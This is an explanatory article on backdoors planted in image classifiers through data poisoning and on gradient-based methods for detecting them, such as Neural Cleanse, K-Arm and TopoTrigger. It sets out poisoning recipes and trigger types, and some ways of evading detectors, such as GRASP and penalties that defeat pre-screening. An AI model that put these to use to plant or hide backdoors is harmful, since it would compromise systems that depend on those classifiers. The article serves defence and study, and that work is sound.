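# Gradient-based detection of backdoors in image classifiers

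## How backdoors are planted and what gradients can show

An image classifier is a program, today almost always a neural network, that assigns an image to one class from a fixed list, such as a list of digits, traffic signs or people's faces. A backdoor is a hidden behaviour that someone has planted in the classifier and that a particular input pattern, called the trigger, activates. The classifier works normally on ordinary images, but when an image contains the trigger, it outputs the target class, which the attacker chose in advance.

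The subject dates from *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017), which showed that an attacker could plant a backdoor in a network that someone pays others to train or downloads ready-made. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the final report of a research programme run by the US intelligence community's research agency, starts from the same situation. Organisations take models from vendors and public repositories, and often cannot see the training data. But they have the trained network, so they can compute its gradients, the slopes that training uses to adjust the network. A family of detection methods uses these gradients to look for backdoors.

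### One poisoned training run

The simplest case in *BadNets* uses MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel greyscale images of handwritten digits. The network has two convolutional layers and two fully connected ones. When trained without a backdoor, it classifies 99.5% of test digits correctly. The attack takes three steps.

1. The attacker picks a trigger: a single bright pixel, or a small pattern of them, in the bottom right corner. Gu and colleagues checked that this corner is always dark in ordinary MNIST images, so no clean digit carries the trigger by accident.
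2. The attacker takes a random share of the training images, stamps the trigger on copies of them and gives the copies false labels. In one version a stamped 3 gets the label 4, a stamped 4 gets the label 5, and so on round the digits.
3. The attacker adds these poisoned images to the training set and trains the network in the usual way.

The third step is ordinary training, though Gu and colleagues sometimes had to adjust the training settings before the error fell. Training changes the network's weights to reduce the loss, a number that measures how far the outputs are from the labels. The stamped copies have labels that don't match the digit in the picture, so the network can only fit them by learning the pattern in the corner.

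The resulting network misclassified 0.48% of clean test digits, against 0.50% for the network without the backdoor, so a customer who tested it on clean held-out images would have found nothing wrong. It failed to assign the attacker's label to only 0.56% of test digits stamped with the trigger. When Gu and colleagues plotted the first layer's filters, they found some that appeared to detect only the trigger.

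They reported that the attack works when 10% of the training images are poisoned. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated it on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, and needed only about 75 poisoned images out of 50,000. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, their review of backdoor defences, that an attacker can also plant a backdoor without poisoning the data, by tampering with the training code or editing the weights directly.

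### Clean accuracy and attack success rate

Two numbers describe a backdoored classifier. Clean accuracy is the share of ordinary test images that it classifies correctly. Attack success rate is the share of triggered images, not already of the target class, that it assigns to the target class. Turner and colleagues write it as

$$\Pr\left[f(T(x)) = y_{\text{target}} \mid y \neq y_{\text{target}}\right]$$

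where $f$ is the classifier, $T$ puts the trigger on image $x$, and $y$ is the true class.

Suppose a test set has 10,000 images, 1,000 in each of ten classes. If the classifier labels 9,400 correctly, its clean accuracy is 94%. If it then assigns 8,910 of the 9,000 images outside the target class to the target class when the trigger is added, the attack success rate is 99%. Without the condition on $y$, which excludes images already in the target class, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would appear to have an attack success rate of 10%, because it would correctly assign 1,000 of the 10,000 triggered images to that class.

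Reported figures do not always follow this definition. *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning* (2017), for example, counts a prediction only if the network's confidence is above 0.85, which makes a high rate harder to reach.

### Types of trigger

- A patch replaces the pixels in one small region with a fixed pattern, as in the MNIST run. Gu and colleagues also used a yellow square about the size of a Post-it note on street signs, and their network then took about 90% of the marked stop signs for speed limits.
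- A blended trigger is a whole second image mixed faintly into the first: $x' = \alpha k + (1-\alpha)x$, where $k$ is the pattern and $\alpha$ its strength. In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, 115 face images with random noise mixed in at $\alpha = 0.2$ planted a backdoor. With a stronger mix of 0.5 at test time the attack success rate was 97.43%, and clean accuracy was 97.82% against 97.83% for an unpoisoned network.
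- A warping trigger adds nothing to the image and bends it slightly instead. Nguyen and Tran (2021), in *WaNet*, move the pixels along a fixed, smooth field of small displacements. Their CIFAR-10 network had a clean accuracy of 94.15% and an attack success rate of 99.55%, and people asked to pick out the altered images erred on 28% of the pictures, against under 8% for four older kinds of trigger.
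- A sample-specific trigger is different for every image. Li, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Invisible Backdoor Attack with Sample-Specific Triggers*, trained an encoder, a network that hides messages in pictures, to write a short string into each image as faint noise. The string stays the same while the noise changes with the picture.
- A feature-space or style trigger changes the look of the whole scene. Cheng, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Feature Space Trojan Attack of Neural Networks by Controlled Detoxification*, used an image-translation network to give each picture the light of a sunset.

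The categories of pixel attacks and feature-space attacks overlap. Cheng and colleagues define a feature-space attack as one where the difference between the original image and its triggered version depends on the image, and they count the older pixel attacks as instances. In practice, people use the term for style triggers.

A network may learn a different trigger from the one the attacker used. In the sunset experiment, the network at first learned to respond to a purplish tint, so a plain colour filter activated the backdoor just as well. Nguyen and Tran's first networks learned pixel-level traces of the warping procedure instead of the warp itself, which made them easy to detect. Both groups responded with extra training. Nguyen and Tran warped a further 20% of the training images with a randomly disturbed version of the field and kept the correct labels, so that only the exact warp would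 activate the backdoor. Cheng and colleagues repeatedly identified the simple features the network had learned, then retrained it to ignore them. Because gradients depend on what the network learned, a detector can find a real backdoor and still recover a pattern that the attacker never applied to any image.

### Labels, targets and source classes

All the attacks described so far change labels. Researchers now call these dirty-label attacks, and *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (2026) contrasts them with clean-label attacks, in which the attacker puts the trigger on images of the target class and keeps their correct labels. Attackers benefit because anybody checking the data would see that a dog labeled "bird" is wrong, while a clean-label attack creates no such mismatch.

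The naive version of the clean-label attack barely works, however. Turner and colleagues tried each of the ten CIFAR-10 classes as the target, stamping a patch on a quarter of its images. The attack success rate exceeded 50% for only one class. The network can already recognise a stamped bird by its shape, so training does little to make it rely on the stamp. They therefore distorted the images first, mildly enough that a person still sees a bird but enough to make its shape a poor guide to the class. With 75 such images, the attack success rate passed 50% on half the classes.

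Attacks also differ in which class they make the model predict. The most common design uses one target class for all images with the trigger. The digit-plus-one attack on MNIST uses a different target for each class, so it succeeds only when the model predicts the target assigned to the image's true class.

A third design sends only triggered images from chosen source classes to the target class, which requires more than poisoning those source classes. In *Demon in the Variant*, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2019) added a trigger to 200 traffic-sign images from a single class, 0.5% of the training set, and relabelled them. The trained network then assigned 54.6% of triggered images from all classes to the target class. To confine the effect, they added cover images, which carry the trigger but come from other classes and keep their correct labels. With 2% attack images and 0.1% cover images,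 the network assigned 97% of triggered source-class images to the target class, compared with 12.1% of triggered images from other classes. An average over all classes would make such an attack look weak, so the success rate for the source class should be reported separately.

### Three gradients

A gradient is a list of slopes. For one image and one label, the gradient of the loss with respect to a set of numbers, such as the pixel values, has one slope per number. Each slope is how fast the loss changes when that number changes slightly and the rest stay fixed. If the slope for a pixel is 0.3, raising that pixel by 0.01 raises the loss by about 0.003.

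A network computes its output in layers. Each layer multiplies the previous layer's outputs by weights, adds constants and applies a simple non-linear function; the results are called the layer's activations. One backward pass through the layers computes all the slopes, and detectors use three sets of them.

- The gradient with respect to the input pixels keeps the network fixed and gives the direction in which to change the image. A 32-by-32 colour image has 3,072 of these slopes. Methods that craft adversarial examples use them, and so does trigger inversion, which reconstructs a possible trigger.
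- The gradient with respect to the activations measures how much each internal feature of an image matters to the output. Some attribution maps, which score the regions of an image by their contribution, build on it. They usually start from the output for one class and leave the loss out.
- The gradient with respect to the weights gives the change that training on this one image would make to the network. Every training image has its own, so one can compare images by comparing these gradients.

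Images that the network gets wrong produce larger weight gradients, as Turner and colleagues note. Once the network learns the trigger, it no longer gets the poisoned images wrong, so their gradients need not be unusually large. Turner and colleagues tracked the loss on their clean-label poisoned images through training and found it similar to the loss on clean images, and often lower. The direction of the gradient may hold more information than its size.

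Pixel gradients can miss a trigger because they describe the effect of small changes, and a trigger can be a large one. In their street-sign network, Gu and colleagues found groups of neurons that were active only when the trigger was present. Many networks, including theirs, use neurons that output zero below a threshold, and the gradient through a neuron in that state is also zero. The gradient at a clean image may therefore contain no information about the neurons that respond to the trigger. A search that takes repeated steps from many different images is more likely to reach inputs that activate those neurons, but it is not guaranteed to do so.

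### One step of a gradient-based attack

The standard way to take repeated steps is projected gradient descent, which Mądry and other colleagues proposed for making adversarial examples, images with a slight change that makes the model misclassify them. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) gives one step as

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi\left(x^{t} + \alpha \cdot \operatorname{sign}\left(\nabla_{x^{t}} L(x^{t}, y)\right)\right)$$

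Here $x^t$ is the image after $t$ steps, $y$ is its true class, $L$ is the loss and $\alpha$ is the step size (unrelated to the blending strength above). Each step computes the slope of the loss for every pixel, keeps only its sign, and moves the pixel by $\alpha$ in the direction that raises the loss. The projection $\Pi$ then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from the original image. It also keeps the result a valid image (*Over-parameterization and Adversarial Robustness in Neural Networks*, 2024).

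Suppose a pixel starts at 120 on a scale of 0 to 255, each step is 2, and the pixel can move at most 8 from its starting value. If the slope stays positive, the pixel goes to 122, 124, 126 and 128. A fifth step would take it to 130, but the projection puts it back at 128.

This version pushes the image away from its true class, but not towards any particular other class. A targeted version replaces $y$ with the chosen class and subtracts the step instead of adding it, so that the loss for that class falls. Both versions require the network's structure and weights, a requirement that *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) lists for this attack. Attackers also use this method. Turner and colleagues ran 100 steps of it to distort their clean-label images.

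Finding a perturbation that changes how a network classifies one image is almost no evidence of a backdoor, since clean networks also have adversarial examples. A perturbation that works on nearly any image is more suspicious, because a trigger does the same, but it is not proof. Gu and colleagues cite earlier work that found single perturbations that fool clean networks on many different images. A detector has to show that the perturbation it found is abnormal, for instance that it is far smaller than those needed to reach the other classes.

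### What a detector has to decide

"Detecting a backdoor" can mean several different things, and they call for different access. The table gives the usual needs of gradient-based methods.

| Question | Weights | Clean images | Training set |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is this model backdoored? | Yes | Usually a small set | No |
| Which class is the target? | Yes | Usually a small set | No |
| Is this training image poisoned? | Yes, of a network trained on the set | Some methods | Yes |
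| Does this incoming image carry the trigger? | Yes | Usually a small set | No |

Someone with a downloaded model can normally attempt the first two questions. Cheng and colleagues define the task as deciding, from the weights and some natural images, whether any transformation would work as a trigger. A detector can get the first question right and the second wrong by flagging a backdoored model because of a class unrelated to the attack, so each question needs its own score.

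Checking incoming images can stop an attack in progress, but it cannot show whether the model has a backdoor until a triggered image arrives. Checking training images suits a developer who has gathered data from untrusted sources and still controls the training.

Most published work concerns models that are already trained, including nearly 60% of the 183 defence papers that Abad and colleagues reviewed. They also describe access to a set of trusted clean images as a standard assumption. Tang and colleagues tried sets ranging from 10% of the training set down to 1%, which would still be 500 images for CIFAR-10. A defender who can only send images to a model and read its outputs cannot compute these gradients directly.

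### AUC and false alarm rate

Most detectors produce a score and flag any model or image that scores above a chosen threshold. The false alarm rate is the share of clean models or images flagged at that threshold. AUC, which doesn't depend on a threshold, is the probability that a random backdoored model scores higher than a random clean one, with ties counting half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. For detectors that score images, AUC compares poisoned or triggered images with clean ones.

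Suppose a detector gives three backdoored models scores of 4.0, 2.5 and 1.2, and four clean models scores of 2.2, 1.5, 1.0 and 0.8. The backdoored model has the higher score in ten of the twelve possible pairs of one backdoored and one clean model, so the AUC is 10/12, or 0.83. With a threshold of 2, the detector catches two of the three backdoored models and flags one of the four clean ones, a false alarm rate of 25%. With a threshold of 2.3, it catches the same two and flags no clean models. The AUC is 0.83 in both cases, so a user cannot tell from it how many false alarms to expect.

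The false alarm rate often matters more than the AUC when detecting poisoned images, because so few images are poisoned. In the CIFAR-10 attack with 75 poisoned images among 50,000, a detector that catches all 75 with a false alarm rate of 1% also flags about 500 clean images, so fewer than one in seven flagged images is poisoned.

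## Reconstructing a patch trigger by gradient descent

In trigger inversion, the defender starts with the trained network and searches for an input change that makes it assign clean images to one class. *Neural Cleanse* (Wang, Yao and colleagues, 2019) described the version that most later detectors of patch triggers build on.

### The mask and the pattern

Neural Cleanse represents a possible trigger with two arrays. The pattern $p$ holds colours and has the same dimensions as an image. The mask $m$ has one number between 0 and 1 for each pixel position, which sets how far the pattern replaces the image there:

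$$x' = (1-m)\cdot x + m\cdot p$$

A pixel takes the pattern's colour where the mask is 1, stays the same where the mask is 0, and keeps 90% of its original value where the mask is 0.1. An ordinary patch has a mask of ones in one region and zeros elsewhere, but Wang and colleagues allow values in between so that gradient descent can adjust the mask gradually.

For each candidate class $t$, the method looks for the mask and pattern that minimise

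$$\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X} \ell\big(f(x'),\,t\big) + \lambda\,\lVert m\rVert_1$$

where $X$ is the set of clean images and $f$ is the network. The loss $\ell$ is the cross-entropy, which falls as the network gives class $t$ a higher probability. The same mask and pattern go on every image, so a change that fools the network on only one of them gains little. The second term penalises size: $\lVert m\rVert_1$ is the sum of all the mask's values. A solid 4-by-4 patch has size 16, but so does a faint mask with the value 0.1 at 160 positions.

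If the weight $\lambda$ is too large, the mask shrinks until the trigger stops working, and if it is too small, the trigger is larger than necessary. Wang and colleagues adjust $\lambda$ during the search so that the trigger sends more than 99% of clean images to class $t$. They can raise it to shrink the mask further while the rate stays above 99%, and lower it to let the mask grow when the rate drops. They found that detection did not depend much on the exact threshold.

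The whole procedure goes as follows.

1. Choose a class $t$ and start from some mask and pattern.
2. Put the current trigger on a batch of clean images and compute the loss with $t$ as the label.
3. Run a backward pass to get the slope of the loss for each pixel, and convert these into slopes for $m$ and $p$.
4. Update both arrays with Adam, a common variant of gradient descent, adjust $\lambda$, and repeat until the trigger stops improving.
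5. Record the final $\lVert m\rVert_1$ as the class score for $t$, and do the same for every other class.
6. Flag the network if one class score lies far below the rest, as measured by the anomaly index.

For one greyscale pixel, let $g$ be the slope of the loss with respect to the pixel's value in the altered image. The third step converts $g$ into a slope for the mask, $g(p-x)+\lambda$, and a slope for the pattern, $g\,m$. Suppose $x = 0.2$, $p = 1.0$, $m = 0.1$ and $g = -0.5$, so that brightening the pixel lowers the loss. The mask's slope is $-0.4+\lambda$, so the mask grows at this pixel if $\lambda = 0.01$ and shrinks if $\lambda = 0.5$. The pattern's slope is only $-0.05$, and it would be zero if the mask were zero.

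### Why the target class should need a small mask

Suppose an attacker has trained a network to assign any image with a certain 4-by-4 patch to class $t$. That patch already solves the defender's problem for class $t$, so the smallest working mask cannot have a size above 16. The other classes have no such shortcut. To move every image to one of them, a change has to outweigh whatever the network normally recognises in all those different images. Wang and colleagues write this as

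$$\delta_{\forall\to t} \le |T_t| \ll \min_{i\ne t}\, \delta_{\forall\to i}$$

where $\delta_{\forall\to i}$ is the smallest change that moves all images to class $i$, and $|T_t|$ is the size of the attacker's trigger. The left-hand inequality holds almost by definition, provided that the trigger works on images of every class. The right-hand one is an assumption about trained networks. It fails if the attacker uses a big trigger or if an innocent class happens to have a small natural trigger.

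Wang and colleagues tested the effect of trigger size by enlarging a white square on traffic-sign images. Once the square grew beyond 14 by 14 pixels, 19% of the image, the target class no longer stood out. The limit was 18% on MNIST and 39% on a network that recognizes the faces of 1,283 people. They attributed the limit to how much change it takes to move images between ordinary classes.

The recovered trigger is often smaller than the real one. In all four networks whose trigger was a white square in the corner, the search found the right location. The recovered mask had size 12.0 on MNIST, compared with 16 for the original, and 171 on a network for larger face photographs, compared with 576. Two other face networks came from an attack that designs the trigger to excite particular neurons. Their recovered masks had sizes of 311 and 574, compared with about 3,500 for the originals, and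 were in a different part of the image. Every recovered trigger still made the network assign more than 97.5% of images to the target class.

The network may have learned a slightly different patch from the one planted, as happened with the sunset and warping triggers. Wang and colleagues also point to the size penalty, which removes any pixels the backdoor doesn't need. This doesn't harm detection, and a smaller mask is easier to spot. But the result is only a rough guide for someone looking for the trigger in, say, camera footage. A search also returns only one trigger per class. When Wang and colleagues planted nine white squares at different positions, all with the same target, one run found and removed only one. Bringing the success rate of all nine below 5% took three rounds of detection and retraining.

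### One search for every class

On the 1,283-person network, each search took an average of 14.6 seconds and the full scan took 5.2 hours. Wang and colleagues put a full scan of their most complicated face networks, with 2,622 classes, at up to 17 days.

That case takes less computation because it covers only triggers that work on images of every class. If the backdoor affects a single source class, the defender has to search over pairs of source and target classes, using images of the supposed source class to look for a trigger to the supposed target. Wang and colleagues tried this on MNIST with one such backdoor and found it. However, $N$ classes make $N(N-1)$ pairs, which is 90 for ten digits, 506 for 23 classes and 999,000 for the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, a large photograph collection.

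In *Backdoor Scanning for Deep Neural Networks through K-Arm Optimization*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2021) found that Neural Cleanse could not finish scanning a 23-class network within 15 hours. The network came from the second round of detection contests held by TrojAI, the US research programme that Reese and colleagues report on.

Stopping most searches early saves time. Wang and colleagues noticed that the first few steps find an approximate trigger and the rest mostly refine it. On the 1,283-person network, they stopped once the list of the 100 classes with the smallest masks had stabilized. They then ran the full search on those 100 classes and on another 100 chosen at random to show what ordinary scores look like. This cut the time to 1.3 hours and still found the target class.

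Shortlisting candidate target classes works only if the true target is on the list. In a 14-class TrojAI network described by Shen and colleagues, a shortlist of five classes chosen after ten optimization steps omitted the target. Across four rounds of the TrojAI contest, shortlisting correctly classified an average of 58% of networks as clean or backdoored. Labeling every network clean would have been about as accurate, since roughly half or more of them were clean.

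### Local minima and scattered masks

Gradient descent moves downhill, so it can get stuck in a local minimum, a dip that is not the lowest point. In *Better Trigger Inversion Optimization in Backdoor Scanning*, Tao, Shen and colleagues (2022) plotted the loss around a Neural Cleanse solution and found several such dips, which they attribute to multiplying the mask by the pattern. The slopes worked out above show that a pixel's colour hardly changes while its mask value is near zero, and that increasing the mask value does not lower the loss while the colour is wrong. A useful pixel can therefore stay out of the trigger because neither its mask value nor its colour improves on its own.

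The masks also tend to be faint and widespread. Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse ten times on a clean CIFAR-10 network, looking for a trigger that makes it classify planes as dogs, and a large share of the mask values fell between 0 and 0.1. One resulting trigger altered 725 of the image's 1,024 pixels and worked on 66% of test images. When they set the smallest mask values to zero a few at a time, the success rate fell quickly once about 150 pixels were left. The trigger therefore depended on the faint changes, and a defender can't simply remove them afterwards. The size penalty does little to discourage them, because 160 pixels at 0.1 add as much to the penalty as 16 at full strength.

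A poor search matters for detection if it makes the target class look like the others. This may have happened in tests by Qiu, Ma and colleagues (2022), reported in *Towards A Critical Evaluation of Robustness for Deep Learning Backdoor Countermeasures*. They used a plain white patch covering 3.5% of the image, the kind of trigger that Neural Cleanse should handle best. They tested four large network designs on both CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, training one clean and one backdoored network for each of the eight combinations. Neural Cleanse judged both networks correctly only for VGG19, the shallowest design, on CIFAR-10. In two combinations it flagged both networks, and in the other five it flagged neither.

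Qiu and colleagues suspect that deeper networks make the trigger harder to reconstruct because they extract more abstract features. This seems plausible, but with one pair of networks per combination, it is hard to separate the effect of depth from random variation between training runs.

An attacker can also deliberately make the search harder. In ordinary backdoored networks, the output varies slowly around triggered images, so a pattern close to the trigger still lowers the loss and guides the search. Reese and colleagues describe GRASP, an attack that makes the output vary faster there, so nearly correct patterns no longer guide the search. GRASP evaded gradient-based detection while the backdoor kept working.

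### Dependence on the clean images

The search probes the network only with the images in $X$. Wang and colleagues mostly used the full training set, but their verdict on each network did not change when they repeated the experiment with half of each test set. For one network, which recognised 65 people, half the test set was 325 images. Shen and colleagues assume that fewer than 20 images per class are available.

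With a small set of images, the search can find a trigger that works on those images but on few others. In their ImageNet tests, Tao and colleagues ran Neural Cleanse on 50 images to find triggers that moved 90% of them to the target class. On other images, these triggers worked 42% of the time on average. The network in these tests was clean, and a planted trigger should carry over better because the attacker trained it to work on many images. Even so, a defender with few images should hold some out of the search and test the recovered trigger on them.

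If a backdoor affects only photographs of one class and $X$ contains none of them, the loss will not guide the search towards the trigger. Tao and colleagues list the need for clean images as a limitation of both their own method and Neural Cleanse, and leave the case where the defender has none to future work.

### Changing pixels without a mask

Tao and colleagues repair the search itself by getting rid of the multiplication. Each colour value in the image gets two adjustable numbers, $b^{+}$ for an increase and $b^{-}$ for a decrease:

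$$x' = \operatorname{clip}\!\left(x + \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh(b^{+})+1\big) - \tfrac{255}{2}\big(\tanh(b^{-})+1\big)\right)$$

The method uses two $\tanh$ functions, one for increases in pixel value and one for decreases, so that the search can leave a pixel unchanged without having to find one precise value. The function $\tanh$ rises from −1 to 1 and is nearly flat at both ends. If $b^{+}$ is well below zero, the increase is almost exactly zero and stays there when $b^{+}$ moves a little. If a single $\tanh$ ran from the largest decrease to the largest increase, "no change" would be on the steepest part of the curve, and few pixels would settle there.

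The size penalty sums similar curves, with a gentler slope, over all pixels, counting only the colour channel that changes most at each pixel. These curves also flatten out, so changing a heavily altered pixel further adds little penalty. This favours a few strong changes over many weak ones. As in Neural Cleanse, the penalty's weight follows the success rate during the search.

The triggers improved a great deal. Tao and colleagues compared the two methods over all class pairs of a clean CIFAR-10 network, where the new triggers worked on 78% of test images and Neural Cleanse's on 66%. When they trimmed the Neural Cleanse triggers to the same number of pixels, the figure dropped to 40%. Over eight class pairs on ImageNet, the new method changed an average of 578 pixels where Neural Cleanse changed about 26,500. The success rate on unseen images was 62% against 42%, and a search took 4.3 minutes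 instead of 9.2. (The paper calls its ImageNet triggers two orders of magnitude smaller; for these eight pairs the ratio is about 46.)

Detection improved much less. On 300 TrojAI networks, some clean and some with patch triggers, the new search raised an existing detector's accuracy by 2 percentage points, from close to 90%. I would expect a small gain like this, because a better search also finds smaller triggers for the other classes, and detection improves only if the gap in trigger size between those classes and the target class widens.

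The gain was clearer on the four networks with warping triggers that Tao and colleagues tried. Neural Cleanse missed all four, and the new search detected them.

### Spending the time on the most promising class

K-Arm, the method of Shen and colleagues, keeps the mask and pattern but changes the order in which the searches run. The name comes from the multi-armed bandit problem, in which a gambler repeatedly chooses among slot machines with unknown payouts. Each arm is one search, either for a target class or for a source–target pair, so $N$ classes give $N + N(N-1) = N^2$ arms. K-Arm advances one search a little, compares the progress of all of them, and chooses which to advance next.

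1. Advance every search by two rounds. A round ends when the search finds a smaller trigger that still moves over 99% of the images, or gives up after ten passes through them.
2. Give each search a priority based on how quickly its trigger has shrunk and how small it is now.
3. Advance the search with the highest priority. In 30% of rounds, pick one at random instead.
4. Stop when a trigger is small enough or the time runs out, and call the network backdoored if the smallest trigger is below a fixed size.

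The priority of search $l$ is

$$A(l) = \frac{\lVert m_{\text{first}}\rVert_1 - \lVert m_{\text{now}}\rVert_1}{\text{time spent}} + \frac{10^5}{\lVert m_{\text{now}}\rVert_1}$$

where $m_{\text{first}}$ is the first mask that worked. (Shen and colleagues print the numerator the other way round, which would penalise shrinking and contradicts their own description.) Suppose one trigger has gone from 40,000 to 10,000 in 30 seconds, and another from 6,000 to 5,000 in 20 seconds. Their priorities are 1,010 and 70, so K-Arm continues with the bigger trigger because it is shrinking fast. Later, when progress slows everywhere, the size term counts for more.

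Two TrojAI networks that Reese and colleagues also show in their final report illustrate how a shortlist can miss the target class. In model 15, the target class has the smallest trigger after one round, so any shortlist would include that class. In model 18, the target's trigger starts out very large and stays larger than many others until the fifth round. A shortlist would have dropped the target class, but K-Arm returns to it when the other searches stall.

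Reese and colleagues report a 62–99% reduction in scanning time compared with Neural Cleanse and ABS, a method that first looks for suspicious neurons and then reconstructs triggers from them. The table shows Shen and colleagues' results for clean networks and networks with patch triggers, averaged over TrojAI rounds 2–4.

| Method | Correct verdicts | Time per network |
|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse | Did not finish | Over 30,000 s |
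| Neural Cleanse with a shortlist | 55% | 3,467 s |
| ABS | 71% | 1,162 s |
| K-Arm scheduling alone | 79% | 1,773 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening | 78% | 139 s |
| K-Arm with pre-screening and symmetry check | 90% | 278 s |

Scheduling alone was slower than ABS, and much of the speed came from pre-screening, which discards unlikely searches before any optimisation. Poisoning trains the network on images from many classes labelled as the target, so the network tends to give the target class a higher output even on clean images. K-Arm therefore keeps a class only if its output ranks in the top quarter for at least 65% of the clean images, with a stricter rule for pairs. On ImageNet this left 20 of 1,000 classes. The symmetry check, which accounts for most of the last gain in accuracy, compares the triggers in both directions between two classes to rule out natural triggers.

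Attackers can also try to evade pre-screening. Shen and colleagues trained CIFAR-10 networks with an extra penalty that kept the target class's output low on clean images. As they strengthened the penalty, K-Arm's detection accuracy fell from 100% to 70% and then 40%, but the networks' accuracy on clean images also fell, from 80% to 71% and then 66%.

Better scheduling does not help when the search never finds the trigger. In samples of 100 backdoored networks from each round, the target class had the smallest trigger in 60–70% of networks after the first two rounds of optimisation and in about 90% at the end. In the remaining 10% or so, the target class never had the smallest trigger, however long K-Arm ran.

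### Connected and varied patches

TopoTrigger, which a team at the research institute SRI International developed for TrojAI, addresses the problem of scattered masks. Reese and colleagues describe two terms that it adds to the loss, one to favour masks with few separate pieces and another to favour candidates that differ from those already found.

TopoTrigger uses persistent homology to measure how prominent each piece of the mask is, because the number of pieces changes in whole steps and has no useful slope. The method treats the mask as a landscape whose height is the mask value, with a water level that falls from 1 to 0. Islands appear at the peaks and merge as the water falls. Prominent pieces are islands that last through a large drop, while ripples merge almost at once. The levels at which an island appears and merges are mask values at particular pixels, so gradient descent can change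 them and remove the surplus islands.

Because the search can get stuck in local minima, TopoTrigger runs it several times, with a diversity term that pushes each new candidate towards a different shape and colour. This raises the chance that at least one run finds the real trigger, but it also produces a large pool of candidates, many of them false. A separate neural network therefore classifies the model as clean or backdoored, using the candidates' shape, colour and number of pieces, and how well they change labels.

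On the first and fourth TrojAI rounds, TopoTrigger did significantly better than other published methods of the time, and Reese and colleagues report that both loss terms contributed. But the judging network must be trained on examples of clean and backdoored models, and its accuracy rose by about 10% for every tenfold increase in their number. Someone with one downloaded classifier and no such collection could still use the two loss terms, but would have to judge the candidates some other way. TopoTrigger also favors connected patches on the assumption that the attacker used one, so it would penalize a trigger made of several separate dots.

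## Deciding from one score per class

A scan for patch triggers produces one mask size per class. Some class always has the smallest mask, even in a clean network, so the defender has to decide whether that mask is abnormally small. Neural Cleanse uses the anomaly index to compare the sizes with one another.

### The anomaly index on ten masks

Suppose a ten-class network gives mask sizes of 40, 90, 93, 95, 98, 100, 102, 105, 107 and 110. The median is 99. The distances from it, in order, are 1, 1, 3, 4, 6, 6, 8, 9, 11 and 59, and their median, the MAD, is 6. Multiplying by 1.4826 turns the MAD into an estimate of the standard deviation, provided that the scores follow a normal distribution. The smallest mask then has an index of

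$$\frac{|40-99|}{1.4826\times 6}\approx 6.6$$

Wang and colleagues flag a class if its index is above 2 and its mask is smaller than the median. The same mask would be only 2.7 standard deviations below the mean, because the 40 itself lowers the mean and inflates the standard deviation. It barely changes the median or the MAD.

If the 40 were 78 instead, the median and the MAD would stay the same, and the index would be 21/8.9, or about 2.4. The rule would still flag the class, although its mask would be only 12 smaller than the next one and the other nine masks differ from each other by as much as 20.

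### What an index above 2 means

Wang and colleagues write that a score with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be an outlier. Their backdoored networks all had an index above 3, for which they give a probability of infection of over 99.7%. Qiu and colleagues likewise write that a model with an index above 2 is more than 95% likely to be backdoored.

These percentages come from the normal distribution, in which about 95% of values lie within two standard deviations of the centre and 99.7% within three. They describe how often a class without a backdoor would score that far out, not the probability that a flagged model has a backdoor, which also depends on how common backdoors are and how many of them the detector catches.

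Suppose that 1 model in 100 is backdoored, and that a detector catches 90% of backdoored models and flags 5% of clean ones. Among 10,000 models, it flags 90 of the 100 backdoored ones and 495 of the 9,900 clean ones. Only 90 of the 585 alarms are true, about 15%. For 95% of the alarms to be true, the detector would have to flag only about 1 in 2,000 clean models.

If half the models are backdoored, the same detector raises 4,500 true alarms and 250 false ones, so about 95% of its alarms are true and the common reading is correct. Researchers often test detectors on collections with about this proportion of backdoored models, which may be why the reading seems natural. But a company checking models from a public repository has no reason to expect that half of them are backdoored.

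A natural trigger may also produce an outlier, and if size is the only evidence, no statistical refinement will distinguish natural triggers from planted ones.

### One test for every class

The 5% false alarm rate in this example is itself optimistic for a threshold of 2, because the detector tests every class and a single outlier is enough to flag the network. Assume that the scores of a clean network are independent and normal, with a known centre and spread. Each class then has a 2.3% chance of falling more than two standard deviations below the centre, and the chance that at least one of $K$ classes does so is

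$$1-(1-0.0228)^K$$

The false alarm rate is 21% for ten classes and 63% for 43, the number in the traffic-sign data. Keeping it at 5% would require a threshold of about 2.6 for ten classes, 3.0 for 43 and 3.9 for 1,283. In practice the defender has to estimate the centre and spread from the same few scores, which should raise the rate further.

Measured false-positive rates for ten classes are close to this. In *Detection of Backdoors in Trained Classifiers Without Access to the Training Set*, Xiang, Miller and Kesidis (2019) ran four versions of Neural Cleanse on 25 clean CIFAR-10 networks with the threshold at 2. The versions flagged one, four, six and seven of the networks, or 4% to 28%. Qiu and colleagues found that the index flagged two of four clean traffic-sign networks and none of four clean ten-class networks. The rate was higher for traffic signs, as expected, but eight networks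 are too few to confirm the difference.

The normal assumption is less reliable with very many classes. For 1,283 classes, it predicts about 29 false flags. Wang and colleagues found 23 in their backdoored face-recognition network of that size, but none in the clean version. Mask sizes cannot fall below zero and their distribution is lopsided, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge, so the lower tail can be much shorter than a normal curve's. The backdoored network's target class had an index of 3.91, just below the corrected threshold of 3.94, so it would not be flagged.

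Wang and colleagues consider the 23 false flags harmless. They retrained the network to ignore the reconstructed triggers for those classes as well, which reduced its accuracy by less than 1%. That helps someone who intends to repair the model anyway, but not someone who has to decide whether to reject a model or accuse a vendor.

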